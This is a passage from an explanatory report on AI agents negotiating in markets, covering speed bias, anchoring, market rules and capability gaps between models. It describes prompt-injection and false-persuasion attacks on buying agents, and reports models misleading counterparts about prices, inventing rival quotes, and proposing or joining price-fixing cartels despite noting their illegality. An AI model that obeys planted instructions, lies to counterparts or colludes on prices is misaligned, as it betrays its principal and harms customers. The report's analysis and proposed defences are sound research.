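Another possible cause is the loop in which an agent works. Once the first proposal arrives, the buying agent in Microsoft's market can pay, which finishes the job, or check for new messages, which may bring nothing. A model whose training rewarded finished tasks would lean towards paying. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Its agent was selling an item listed at $34.99 to three buyers, who opened between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent dealt only with the buyer who opened at $10.50. That buyer could have paid $25.40, while one of the two it ignored could have paid $40.11. After reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a score for each result, the agent used its first three turns to test all three buyers. The paper attributes the earlier behaviour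 to a habit in standard models of closing any deal instead of seeking a good one. The evidence comes from comparing transcripts, and the agent was a seller that chose the highest opening bid, not the earliest. Still, it suggests that better training could remove the haste, which makes a basic limit of language models a less likely cause.

### Opening prices

Even an agent that waits and bargains may pay more because of the seller's opening price. Suppose the chair's seller opens at $65, the buyer's agent counters with $42, and the two concede equally until they meet at $53.50. If the seller opens at $85 and the buyer's agent still counters with $42, they meet at $63.50. If the higher opening also leads the buyer's agent to counter with $50, they meet at $67.50, which is still under the buyer's $70 limit.

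The second effect, where the opening offer shifts the other side's own first move, is more surprising. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found it among agents trading in a simulated market. A seller who joins this market must undercut the lowest price on offer, so its price depends on earlier ones. Buyers could open at any price, but their first bids clustered around the first offer, which varied widely from run to run.

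*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) had agents haggle over a camera. Final prices were generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and lower on average when the buyer opened. Letting the buying agent name the first price is probably only a partial fix. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), 12 of 13 agents did better as sellers than as buyers, and the models that opened highest as sellers, including Claude Opus 4.7, had the largest advantage. Yet each model's pattern of gains at the close persisted when it could no longer choose the opening price. How quickly an agent concedes seems to matter as well as where it starts.

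Some anchoring is reasonable, because an opening price carries information about what the other side wants. Agents can also learn to use it as a tactic. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with a budget of $56 learned to open very low. In one example it settled at $30 with a seller whose cost was $23.24, which gave the buyer about four-fifths of the surplus. If both sides learn to open aggressively, more negotiations may fail. *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining* (2026), an experiment on dividing the shares of a new company, found that aggressive opening offers made agreement less likely but brought better terms when the parties agreed.

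### How sellers would respond

Suppose three restaurants make equally good offers and the buying agents behave like Sonnet 4.5. The fastest restaurant would win 14 of 15 orders, whereas each would win five if the agents compared offers. Its rivals would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food or lowering their prices. They could reply faster by running their selling agents on smaller, faster models, or by sending a proposal before answering the customer's questions. Sending proposals early would produce more wrong orders if the proposal form leaves out amenities.

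Prices would also rise. A seller that expects its offer to arrive first has no reason to undercut competitors and can ask for almost anything the buying agent will accept. In the meal example, offers would drift from the $8–$12 range towards $12. A patient agent would then find fewer low offers, so one customer's hasty agent makes shopping worse for other customers.

In automated financial markets, competition on speed is so intense that some traders pay for a head start. *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026) describes Timeboost, an auction that sells cryptocurrency traders a 200-millisecond advantage for one minute at a time. Two traders dominate the auction, which leaves the market open to quiet collusion. Restaurants have much less to gain from a fifth of a second, but a platform could sell them a head start in the same way.

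### Market rules that remove the reward for speed

A buying agent could collect offers for a fixed period, say five minutes for a meal or a day for a kitchen repair, before choosing. Arriving first would then give an offer no advantage. Sellers might respond with offers that expire after thirty seconds, so the rule would also have to keep every offer open until the period ends. Instructions achieved little on the shopping sites, so the payment software should enforce the wait by refusing to pay before time is up.

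If the agent compares offers in the order they arrived, list-position bias could again favor the fastest sellers. To avoid this, ordinary code can shuffle the offers, or discard those that miss a requirement and sort the rest by price.

The market could instead keep all offers sealed, so that sellers cannot see their rivals' prices, and release them together. This also protects against what traders call a *last look*, where a fast bidder sees the other bids and still has time to beat them. But *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) points out that whoever runs the auction may have a reason to leak early bids to the fastest bidders.

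With sealed offers, the buyer can pay the winning seller either its own asking price or the second-lowest one. If the buyer pays the asking price, each seller will ask for somewhat more than its true minimum, and the seller with the lowest minimum may ask too much and lose to another. If the buyer pays the second-lowest price, sellers can do no better than ask for their true minimum, but buyers may find the rule hard to follow. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies the same problem with buyers as the bidders. In its simulations, simple auctions in which winners pay what they bid lost much less value than the theoretical worst case. That favours paying the winning seller its asking price, although the study measures the total value created, not the buyers' share of it.

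Requiring a minimum number of quotes is even easier, and in the meal example a minimum of three would save $1 on average. But this would weaken the reward for speed without removing it, because sellers would still race to be among the first three. A dishonest seller could also answer under three names. The rule should count only offers that meet every requirement, and it needs a time limit in case only one seller has what the customer wants.

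All of these rules take time and computing. The specification and checking tool that Li and colleagues added made their agents run 2.6 times as long, which could cost more than it saves on a cheap meal. For small purchases, it may work better to set a cutoff price, so that the agent buys at once if an offer is low enough and otherwise waits for more. Fast sellers would still have an advantage under this rule, but only if their prices were also low.

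A buyer can adopt a waiting period, a minimum number of quotes or a cutoff on its own, but sealed offers need the marketplace's cooperation. A marketplace that sells prominent placement may prefer not to cooperate.

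## Can one agent manipulate another?

A seller that doesn't answer first can still try to win the order through what it writes. A buying agent relies largely on the seller's own listings and messages, and often has no other source to check them against.

### False descriptions in Microsoft's market

*Magentic Marketplace* uses one honest business description as a control and five dishonest ones. Three relied on persuasion. One listed fake awards and certificates, one cited a huge following and glowing reviews, both made up, and one warned that nearby restaurants might cause food poisoning. The other two used prompt injection. The basic version contained a fake system instruction to choose this restaurant every time. The strong version imitated an emergency alert, with false claims of official action against rival restaurants and an order not to contact them.

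The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business on average. The honest control matters because a restaurant can also win orders fairly. If three equally good restaurants shared three orders, each would get one on average, so a score of 1.0 would not be a sign of manipulation.

None of the five tactics had any real effect on Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the tactics well, typically sending dishonest businesses less than one payment in three. Gemini was most vulnerable to the strong injection in the restaurant market, which apparently cut its payments to the honest restaurants to 1.6 out of three. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and the smallest Qwen3 model did much worse. Prompt injection often sent all their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards and invented popularity were enough to win extra payments from the two smaller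 models.

The larger Qwen3 model paid the dishonest businesses very little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. The chart caption in Microsoft's web summary describes GPT-4.1 as far more vulnerable than Gemini, but the chart shows GPT-4o, not GPT-4.1, so the caption probably names the wrong model.

The test was easy on the buying agents in one respect, because each dishonest description was fixed in advance. A real seller could see which wording brought in orders and keep improving it.

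### Why persuasion and prompt injection need different defences

Persuasion gives an agent false evidence, but the agent may still be trying to serve its principal, and its choice might even be good if the evidence were true. Prompt injection gives the agent a new instruction, and an agent that follows it has stopped working for its principal.

| Seller's text | Should it change the choice if true? | What would stop it |
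|---|---|---|
| Fake award | Hardly, because the customer asked for certain items and amenities at the lowest price | Checking with the body that gives the award |
| Invented popularity | Hardly, for the same reason | Reviews that only paying customers can leave |
| Scare story about a rival | Yes | Checking the health department's records |
| Planted instruction | No, because a seller has no authority over the buyer's agent | Keeping the seller's text away from the software that pays |

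An agent cannot protect itself from persuasion by ignoring everything sellers claim, because some warnings about food poisoning are true. It has to estimate how often similar claims are true. Suppose 2% of restaurants have a real award and all of them advertise it, while 10% of the others advertise a fake one. Out of 1,000 restaurants, 20 would make the claim truthfully and 98 falsely, so only about one claim in six would be true. The agent could settle the matter by checking the award body's own list, which is more reliable than even a careful reading of the restaurant's description.

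Defending against prompt injection calls for a change in how the agent is built. One model could read the seller's text and copy the menu, prices and amenities into a fixed form. A second model, the only one able to pay, would see just the form. A planted instruction to ignore other restaurants would then have no field to go into. Neither the form nor a filter for suspicious instructions would catch a restaurant that falsely lists live music, because that claim belongs in the form and isn't an instruction.

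Some attacks combine an order with false information. Microsoft's strong injection contained an order, which the form would block, and a false report about rival restaurants, which could still get through if the form had a field for safety warnings.

### Lies about prices

Microsoft's tests did not examine whether selling agents would lie on their own, because the researchers wrote the false text themselves. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen tested this in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) by having each of five models bargain with a copy of itself over ten cheap groceries. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

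The seller's reservation price for a kilogram of rice was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00, so both sides could always gain from a deal. In each of up to six rounds, both agents named a price and wrote a message at the same time. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each model played 80 negotiations under each of four arrangements, in which both agents, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither knew the other's reservation price.

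GPT-5.2 then read the transcripts and rated how honest agents were about their own reservation prices, on a scale from 0 to 4. Outright lies scored 0, misleading but technically true claims scored 1, and keeping quiet without lying scored 2. When only one agent knew both prices, that agent's average score was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model, so misleading claims were normal. One Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one, on a product worth a few dollars. (The researchers use words like "lying" as metaphors for what the messages do, without attributing intentions to the models.)

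A language model did the scoring, which is a weakness, particularly because the judge was an OpenAI model and rated the two OpenAI models slightly more honest than the two Claude models. But Qwen scored the same as the OpenAI models, so the gap was not simply due to bias toward OpenAI models.

The misleading claims did not pay. Game theory predicts that an agent that knows both reservation prices will take most of the surplus, but in this study it got the smaller share with every model:

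| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knew both prices | Seller's share when only the buyer knew both prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

If the rice seller would take $1.50 and the buyer would pay $2.50, a Sonnet 4.6 buyer that did not know the seller's minimum would pay about $1.80, well below the even split of $2.00. The researchers attribute this to anchoring. The agent that knew less opened with an ambitious price, and the agent that knew more conceded towards it. A tougher bargainer with the same knowledge would have held out for nearly the whole dollar between the two limits, so these results offer little reassurance to a principal whose limit leaks.

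Training can produce that tougher bargainer. The same team used reinforcement learning on an older small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own share of the surplus. Training the buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the surplus, and training the seller moved it the other way by 35% or 47%, depending on the method. With one method, the trained seller's average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. Honesty scores fell by 0.35 for the trained buyer and by up to 0.72 for the trained seller, although the training did not reward deception. *EvoEmo* (2025) reports that selling agents optimised for price similarly took up pressure tactics and small lies, such as falsely mentioning another interested buyer.

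### Lies about the goods and about rival offers

A lie about a reservation price costs the other side less than a lie about the product. In the chair deal, the seller would take $40 and the buyer would pay $70. If his agent claims he needs at least $60 and hers believes it, she pays $60 instead of $50 and still gains $10. Claiming a minimum of $75 would backfire, because it would end the talks and lose the whole $30 surplus. But if the chair's height adjuster is broken and his agent denies it, she may pay $50 for a chair worth $20 to her, and lose $30.

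Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, simulated the sale of a used car with an asking price of $12,600 and a failing transmission that would cost about $6,000 to replace. They told the selling agent to hide the fault, so the experiment did not measure how often agents would do so unprompted. When a third model read the selling agent's private reasoning and warned the buyer's agent of any concealment it found, buyers walked away more often, but the weaker models still often accepted bad deals. Outside a laboratory, a buyer would get these warnings only if the seller let someone read its agent's reasoning, whereas a mechanic's inspection could reveal the fault whatever the agent wrote.

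Buying agents also lie. In June 2026, Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, caught Claude Fable 5 falsely telling a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price (*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Claude Opus 5 later invented competitor quotes in the same kind of test, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A supplier's agent can protect itself fairly easily by giving no discount for a rival quote unless it can see the quote and confirm it with the rival.

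### When sellers' agents keep prices up together

Besides exploiting each other, agents can cooperate in ways that harm principals on the other side of the market. For example, two selling agents can keep prices high together, which benefits their own principals and hurts buyers. They may do this without exchanging any messages.

Suppose two food stalls share 100 customers a day and each meal costs them $6 to make. At $10 a meal, each stall sells 50 and earns $200. A stall that cut its price to $9 would win all 100 customers and earn $300 that day. If the other stall responded and both ended up charging $8, each would earn only $100 a day. The first stall would gain $100 once and lose $100 every day after, so an agent that expects to keep selling has a reason to leave the price at $10. When sellers keep prices high this way without an agreement, economists call it *tacit collusion*. Competition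 law targets agreements between people and may not cover it.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied pricing agents built on language models. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), these agents reached prices and profits above the competitive level although nobody had told them to collude, and small changes in the prompt's wording made a large difference. The agents' written plans suggested that they avoided price cuts partly because they expected the other side to retaliate.

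High prices alone do not prove collusion. Two agents might both charge $10 because each expects punishment for a cut, or because neither has considered charging $9. A competitor that tried $9 would start a price war in the first case and bring the price down at once in the second. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) separates these cases by defining collusion by how the agents would react to a price cut. Earlier evidence that language models punish price cuts was indirect, coming from correlations between one firm's price and its rival's previous price, or from what the agents wrote when researchers reset them with planted plans.

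Collusion between AI sellers depends heavily on how many there are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that put weight on future profits priced 22% above the competitive level when there were two of them, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Collusion also broke down when language models faced Q-learning agents, an older kind of pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error and could not read the language models' signals. These results suggest that silent collusion is a small risk among a city's 300 restaurants and a larger one in a town with two plumbers. Better prompts could increase the risk, however. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically refined prompts made collusion more stable, and it carried over to markets the agents had not seen before.

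*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that selling agents colluded more when they could message each other, and that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Regulatory oversight in the simulation reduced collusion, but agents under time pressure could keep colluding despite it.

Some newer models openly propose price-fixing or agree to it. In Andon Labs' competitive test, models run rival vending machines and can email each other. Across five runs, only Fable 5 suggested price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such invitations, and GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally inclined to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus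 4.8 did, and it proposed coordination more than twice as often per email.

The models did not act out of ignorance of the rules. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was unethical and illegal even in a simulation, but later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, and then moved towards similar schemes. Fable 5 noted in its reasoning that the customers were simulated, so it might act differently with real ones, but a customer would be unwise to count on that.

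Members of these cartels sometimes broke their agreements. In a July 2026 run described by TechCrunch and quoted by Reece (2026), three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 price truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Undercutting helps customers only if it goes on for long enough. Sol's first cut saved them one cent a bottle, leaving the price 64 cents above cost.

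A marketplace could ban messages between competing sellers, which would prevent open proposals to collude. The ban would not stop tacit collusion, because each agent can still see the others' prices.

### Do copies of the same model go easy on each other?

A buyer and a seller may well use agents that run on the same model. The two agents might recognise each other's style, or simply reason alike, and settle too easily.

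When two agents haggle over a single price, equal leniency on both sides would do little harm. The woman would get back whatever her agent's leniency lost her on the chair, because the man's agent would be lenient too. She would lose out if the model were more lenient as a buyer than as a seller, which is possible, since nearly all the agents in *TERMS-Bench* did better as sellers.

The grocery experiment gives some evidence that agents are not especially kind to copies of themselves. Every untrained model in it faced its own copy, and the agents routinely misled their copies. When the researchers trained a single version of Qwen3-8B to play both sides, prices generally favoured the seller rather than settling into even splits. The agents also closed fewer deals than before training, which destroyed up to 14% of the available surplus.

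This does not settle the question, because an agent that misleads a copy of itself might mislead a different model more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues paired untrained models only with themselves. A proper test would keep the goods and price limits fixed and change the model on one side only. It should record how quickly each side concedes and how much private information it volunteers, as well as the final price, which would not change if both sides were equally lenient. None of the experiments described here makes that comparison.

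A shared model is more of a concern among sellers, because sellers that are lenient with each other raise prices for every buyer. Collusion broke down between language models and Q-learning agents, which suggests that similar agents collude more easily. But those two kinds of software differ far more than two language models do, and the vending machine cartels formed between models from different companies.

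### Do stronger models solve the problem?

There is a good case that AI agents are becoming resistant to prompt injection. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the main supporting figures, which come from Anthropic's own report on the model. No attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Microsoft's 2025 results also suggest that resistance is improving, since the small models and the oldest one did worst.

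Zero out of 129 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. More importantly, a seller's agent in a negotiation gets another chance with every message. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, published in The Decoder, reports that a single strong attack on that earlier model succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 38% of the time, and at least one of a hundred 99% of the time. The lower real figures suggest that some targets resist however often the attacker tries, while others fail quite soon.

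A live opponent can adapt its attacks as well as repeat them. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's report on Fable 5, adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that worked, 200 attempts would bring 0.8 successes on average. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked, the defence held in nearly every scenario. Either way, the result may not carry over to negotiation, where an agent has to read and respond to its opponent's arguments as part of its job.

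Scale also favours the attacker. An attack that works only 2% of the time would pose little risk to one careful buyer, but a dishonest seller that tried it on 1,000 buyers' agents would still succeed with about 20 of them.

The case is much weaker for lying and for gullibility. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also rated how readily the less-informed agent believed the other, from 0 (very distrustful) to 4 (fully trusting). When only one side knew both prices, GPT-5.5 scored 2.31 as a buyer and 2.51 as a seller. Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, was only slightly more trusting, at 2.48 and 2.69. In the vending machine tests, Opus 4.8 was clearly more honest than earlier Claude models, but the later Fable 5 and Opus 5 went back to inventing quotes. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 also did worse at running the business, so a company that chose its agent by profit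 alone might well have kept an older, less honest one.

Sellers will also have the stronger models and can use them to write more convincing lies, so the marketplace has to provide some of the protection. If it removed a seller after the first planted instruction it detected, the seller could not keep trying. At Opus 4.5's rates, that would cut the chance of a successful attack from 63% to closer to 5%, as long as the marketplace noticed the failed attempts. A dishonest seller could come back under a new name, so the rule would work only where opening a new account was slow or expensive.

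## Does the side with the stronger model get the better deal?

A buyer can pay too much even when nobody lies to her agent, because the agent on the other side may bargain better. The *capability gap* is the difference in strength between the models acting for the two sides. In most experiments the stronger model gets the better price. This advantage is fairly reliable when both models come from the same company, but much less reliable when they come from different ones.

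### What a weaker model cost buyers and sellers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models negotiate over real products. They collected retail prices for 100 vehicles, electronic devices and homes, had GPT-4o estimate the seller's cost for each, and used 50 of the products in the tests. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the selling agent knew the cost. The buying agent had a budget at one of five levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest level, no deal could leave both sides better off. The buying agent made the first offer, and the agents then alternated for up to 30 rounds. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself.

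The models were OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Newer models have since replaced them all. o3 bargained best overall, winning large discounts as a buyer and conceding little as a seller. GPT-3.5 did worst across the two roles.

To estimate the financial effect of the capability gap, the researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models as the weak ones. They compared seven pairings on the 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

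| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount off retail | Average payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% less |
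| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

The last column compares prices, so it understates what a weak seller loses in profit. Say a laptop retails at $1,000 and costs the shop $800. At the average discounts in the table, two strong agents would settle at $939 and the shop would make $139. If only the shop used GPT-3.5, the price would fall to about $827 and the shop's profit would fall by four-fifths, to about $27. If only the buyer used GPT-3.5, she would pay $970, $31 more than with a strong agent.

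The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the homes in the sample largely determine that column. The discounts appear to count every product equally, and they follow the same pattern. Both columns leave out failed negotiations, which can be another way to lose. As sellers, o3 and GPT-4o-mini closed fewer deals than average, and GPT-4o-mini's high profit per deal did not make up for the sales it missed. GPT-3.5 closed many deals at thin margins. GPT-4.1 best balanced the number of deals with the profit on each, and it earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

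To test the effect of size, the researchers also had six versions of Qwen2.5 bargain with each other and with DeepSeek-R1. The versions ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion *parameters*, the numbers that a model learns in training. In both tests, the larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and better prices as sellers. This isolates the effect of size better than the comparison between companies does, because versions of one model differ in fewer other ways than models from different developers.

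### Why the seller's model mattered more

Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. Zhu and colleagues report this gap without explaining it, but the design of their test suggests a reason.

Both agents could see the retail price, and strong sellers stayed close to it. Two strong agents settled only about 6% below retail, so a weak buying agent could lose little more than that 6% unless it paid above retail. A weak selling agent could give away its whole margin between retail and cost. GPT-3.5 seems to have given away much of its margin to every buyer, strong or weak, which would explain why the buyer's model made so little difference. The buying agent also had no other seller to turn to and didn't know the seller's cost, so the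 selling agent controlled how far the price fell.

If that is the reason, the imbalance should shrink when there is no public retail price to rely on. It did in Anthropic's trial with second-hand goods, where buyers and sellers lost about the same amount when they had the weaker model.

Zhu and colleagues worry mainly about shoppers who run small models on their phones and bargain with merchants' large ones. A 2% loss on every purchase would add up, and would come to $600 on a $30,000 car. But their figures suggest that small shops and people selling their own cars have more reason to worry, because a seller whose usual margin is 10% could lose most of it by using the wrong model.

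### Project Deal

Anthropic ran its trial in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026. It recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100, which it paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed each volunteer about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent.

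The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat program. Software gave them turns in random order, and on its turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. No person approved any of the deals.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning that people had to hand over the goods. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after they had filled in a survey about all four.

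In the real market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. They negotiated in ordinary language, with no set procedure for making offers.

The comparison between the models comes from the two mixed markets, where the same person, with the same belongings and instructions, could have Opus in one and Haiku in the other. Participants closed about two more deals on average when Opus represented them. Listed items were also about seven percentage points more likely to sell when Opus was the seller, though that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

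Opus also got better prices. Anthropic found 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. A broader estimate compared prices for the same item across all 782 deals in the four markets. In that estimate, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Those differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was $20.05.

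Two items show how the gap could arise. A seller's Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. An old folding bike in need of repair sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller both times. These cases are hand-picked, and their price differences are many times the average.

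The averages may also overstate Opus's skill at haggling. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the agents chose whom to trade with, so the estimates would include any advantage Opus had in finding keen buyers. This hardly matters to the participant, since finding a keen buyer is part of an agent's job.

These losses are small for one person. Across the four markets, the average participant made nearly three sales and three purchases per market, so at these rates having Haiku would have cost that person about $14 in worse prices. At the same percentages, the loss on a $2,000 kitchen repair would be about $250.

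When the buyer and seller both upgrade to a stronger model, their price advantages nearly cancel out. Anthropic estimates that replacing a Haiku seller with Opus raises the price by $2.68 and replacing a Haiku buyer with Opus lowers it by $2.45, so upgrading both changes the price by only 23 cents. Each side still has a reason to pay for the better model, but together they would gain only from the extra deals that better agents close.

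### Did the losing side notice?

The participants rated each deal for fairness from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning an even deal. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05, and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are getting worse deals.

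That may well be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Anthropic describes the two ends of the fairness scale as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If those parties were the buyer and the seller, bad deals for Haiku buyers and bad deals for Haiku sellers would pull the average in opposite directions. They could cancel out and leave an average near 4, even if people had recognised both kinds of deal as unfair.

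Participants also ranked the four markets by the goods and money each would have left them with. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus market higher and 11 ranked the Haiku market higher. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. If 60% of all users truly preferred their Opus results, a survey of this size would fall short of that threshold more than four times out of five.

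Still, these participants had an unusually good chance to notice, because they saw the results of all four markets before answering. The bike's owner could see that it might have sold for $65. In an ordinary market, she would have seen only the $38 and been even less likely to suspect her agent.

The trial has other limits. Its participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues, and half of the items sold for $12 or less. One volunteer told Claude that he wanted colleagues to think of him as nice and not as a haggler. Strangers with more money at stake would probably tell their agents to bargain harder, and a business might use an agent trained specifically to negotiate. Both could widen the gap. Anthropic also compared its best model with its smallest, a bigger difference than many buyers and sellers will face.

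### Newer models from different companies

In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), an agent runs an online business for a simulated year, which includes haggling with simulated suppliers. Of the 18 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the largest share of the bargaining range, 81%, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 kept the smallest, 60%. An agent that accepted every opening quote would have kept 50%. On a purchase where supplier and buyer had $100 to divide, Claude Opus 4.7 would gain about $21 more than Kimi K2.6.

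The suppliers in that test followed six fixed patterns of behaviour, and the pattern mattered much less than the model. But a model's rank could move by as many as thirteen places depending on the type of supplier, so an overall ranking is a rather poor guide to how a model will do in a buyer's next negotiation.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* is a stronger test of the capability gap because it had models from different companies bargain against each other. It ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts, using a strong, a middling and a basic model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how much demand there would be for the goods.

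Among models from one company, the results agree with Project Deal. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Before counting the cost of delay, the stronger models also reached 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the basic ones. Of the basic models' negotiations, 19.2% ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with none for the strongest models. A principal with a weak agent therefore risks losing money as well as getting a slightly worse price.

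Strength did not predict who won when models from different companies bargained with each other. Each company's models seem to have their own bargaining style. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's strongest model conceded a lot as a seller, so it kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to the other two companies' strongest models, the lowest share of the three sellers. Google's strongest model kept 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller.

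This qualifies the result of Project Deal, in which Opus and Haiku both came from Anthropic. That result probably holds for anyone choosing between a company's large and small models. But the model with the best test scores will not necessarily be the best negotiator, since the strongest Qwen model would have left a seller worse off than a less capable model that tends to bargain harder. These bargaining habits may also change with the next version, because developers adjust how agreeable their models are.

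The differences look smaller among the best models. *TERMS-Bench* measured how badly agents misjudged what kind of opponent they faced, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.229, GPT-5.4 0.242 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.271. Even Opus 4.7 earned only about three-quarters of what an ideal negotiator could have earned, so better models could still outperform these.

The better negotiators differ from the others in fairly ordinary ways. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compared models from 2025 and found that they differed most in how high they opened as sellers. Patience also mattered. As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished in 5.7 rounds on average and got a small share of the surplus, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro took 7.1 rounds and got a large share. Opus's advantage with the ruby began with an opening price $20 higher than Haiku's.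 A user might hope to get a weak model to behave this way by instructing it to.

### Can instructions close the gap?

In Project Deal, telling an agent to be aggressive made little difference. Some volunteers asked for hard bargaining and low opening bids, and others asked for kindness. Anthropic had Claude identify from the interviews which participants had wanted aggression. These participants' items were not significantly more likely to sell, and their agents did not pay less as buyers. The items that did sell went for about $6 more, but these participants had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average, and the difference was no longer significant after Anthropic adjusted for asking price.

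The agents could follow instructions. One participant, Rowan, asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept it up while buying the folding bike. It countered the $75 asking price with $55, and the two sides settled on $65. The instruction changed the wording of the offers more than their size, so the haggling may have followed much the same steps without the cowboy voice.

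The asking price is also an instruction. A seller who tells her agent to ask for $40 will seldom get $60, whatever tone the agent uses. But Project Deal cannot show how much asking prices matter, because people who asked for more may have owned better things. Its evidence about instructions is also weaker than its evidence about models, because participants chose their instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random.

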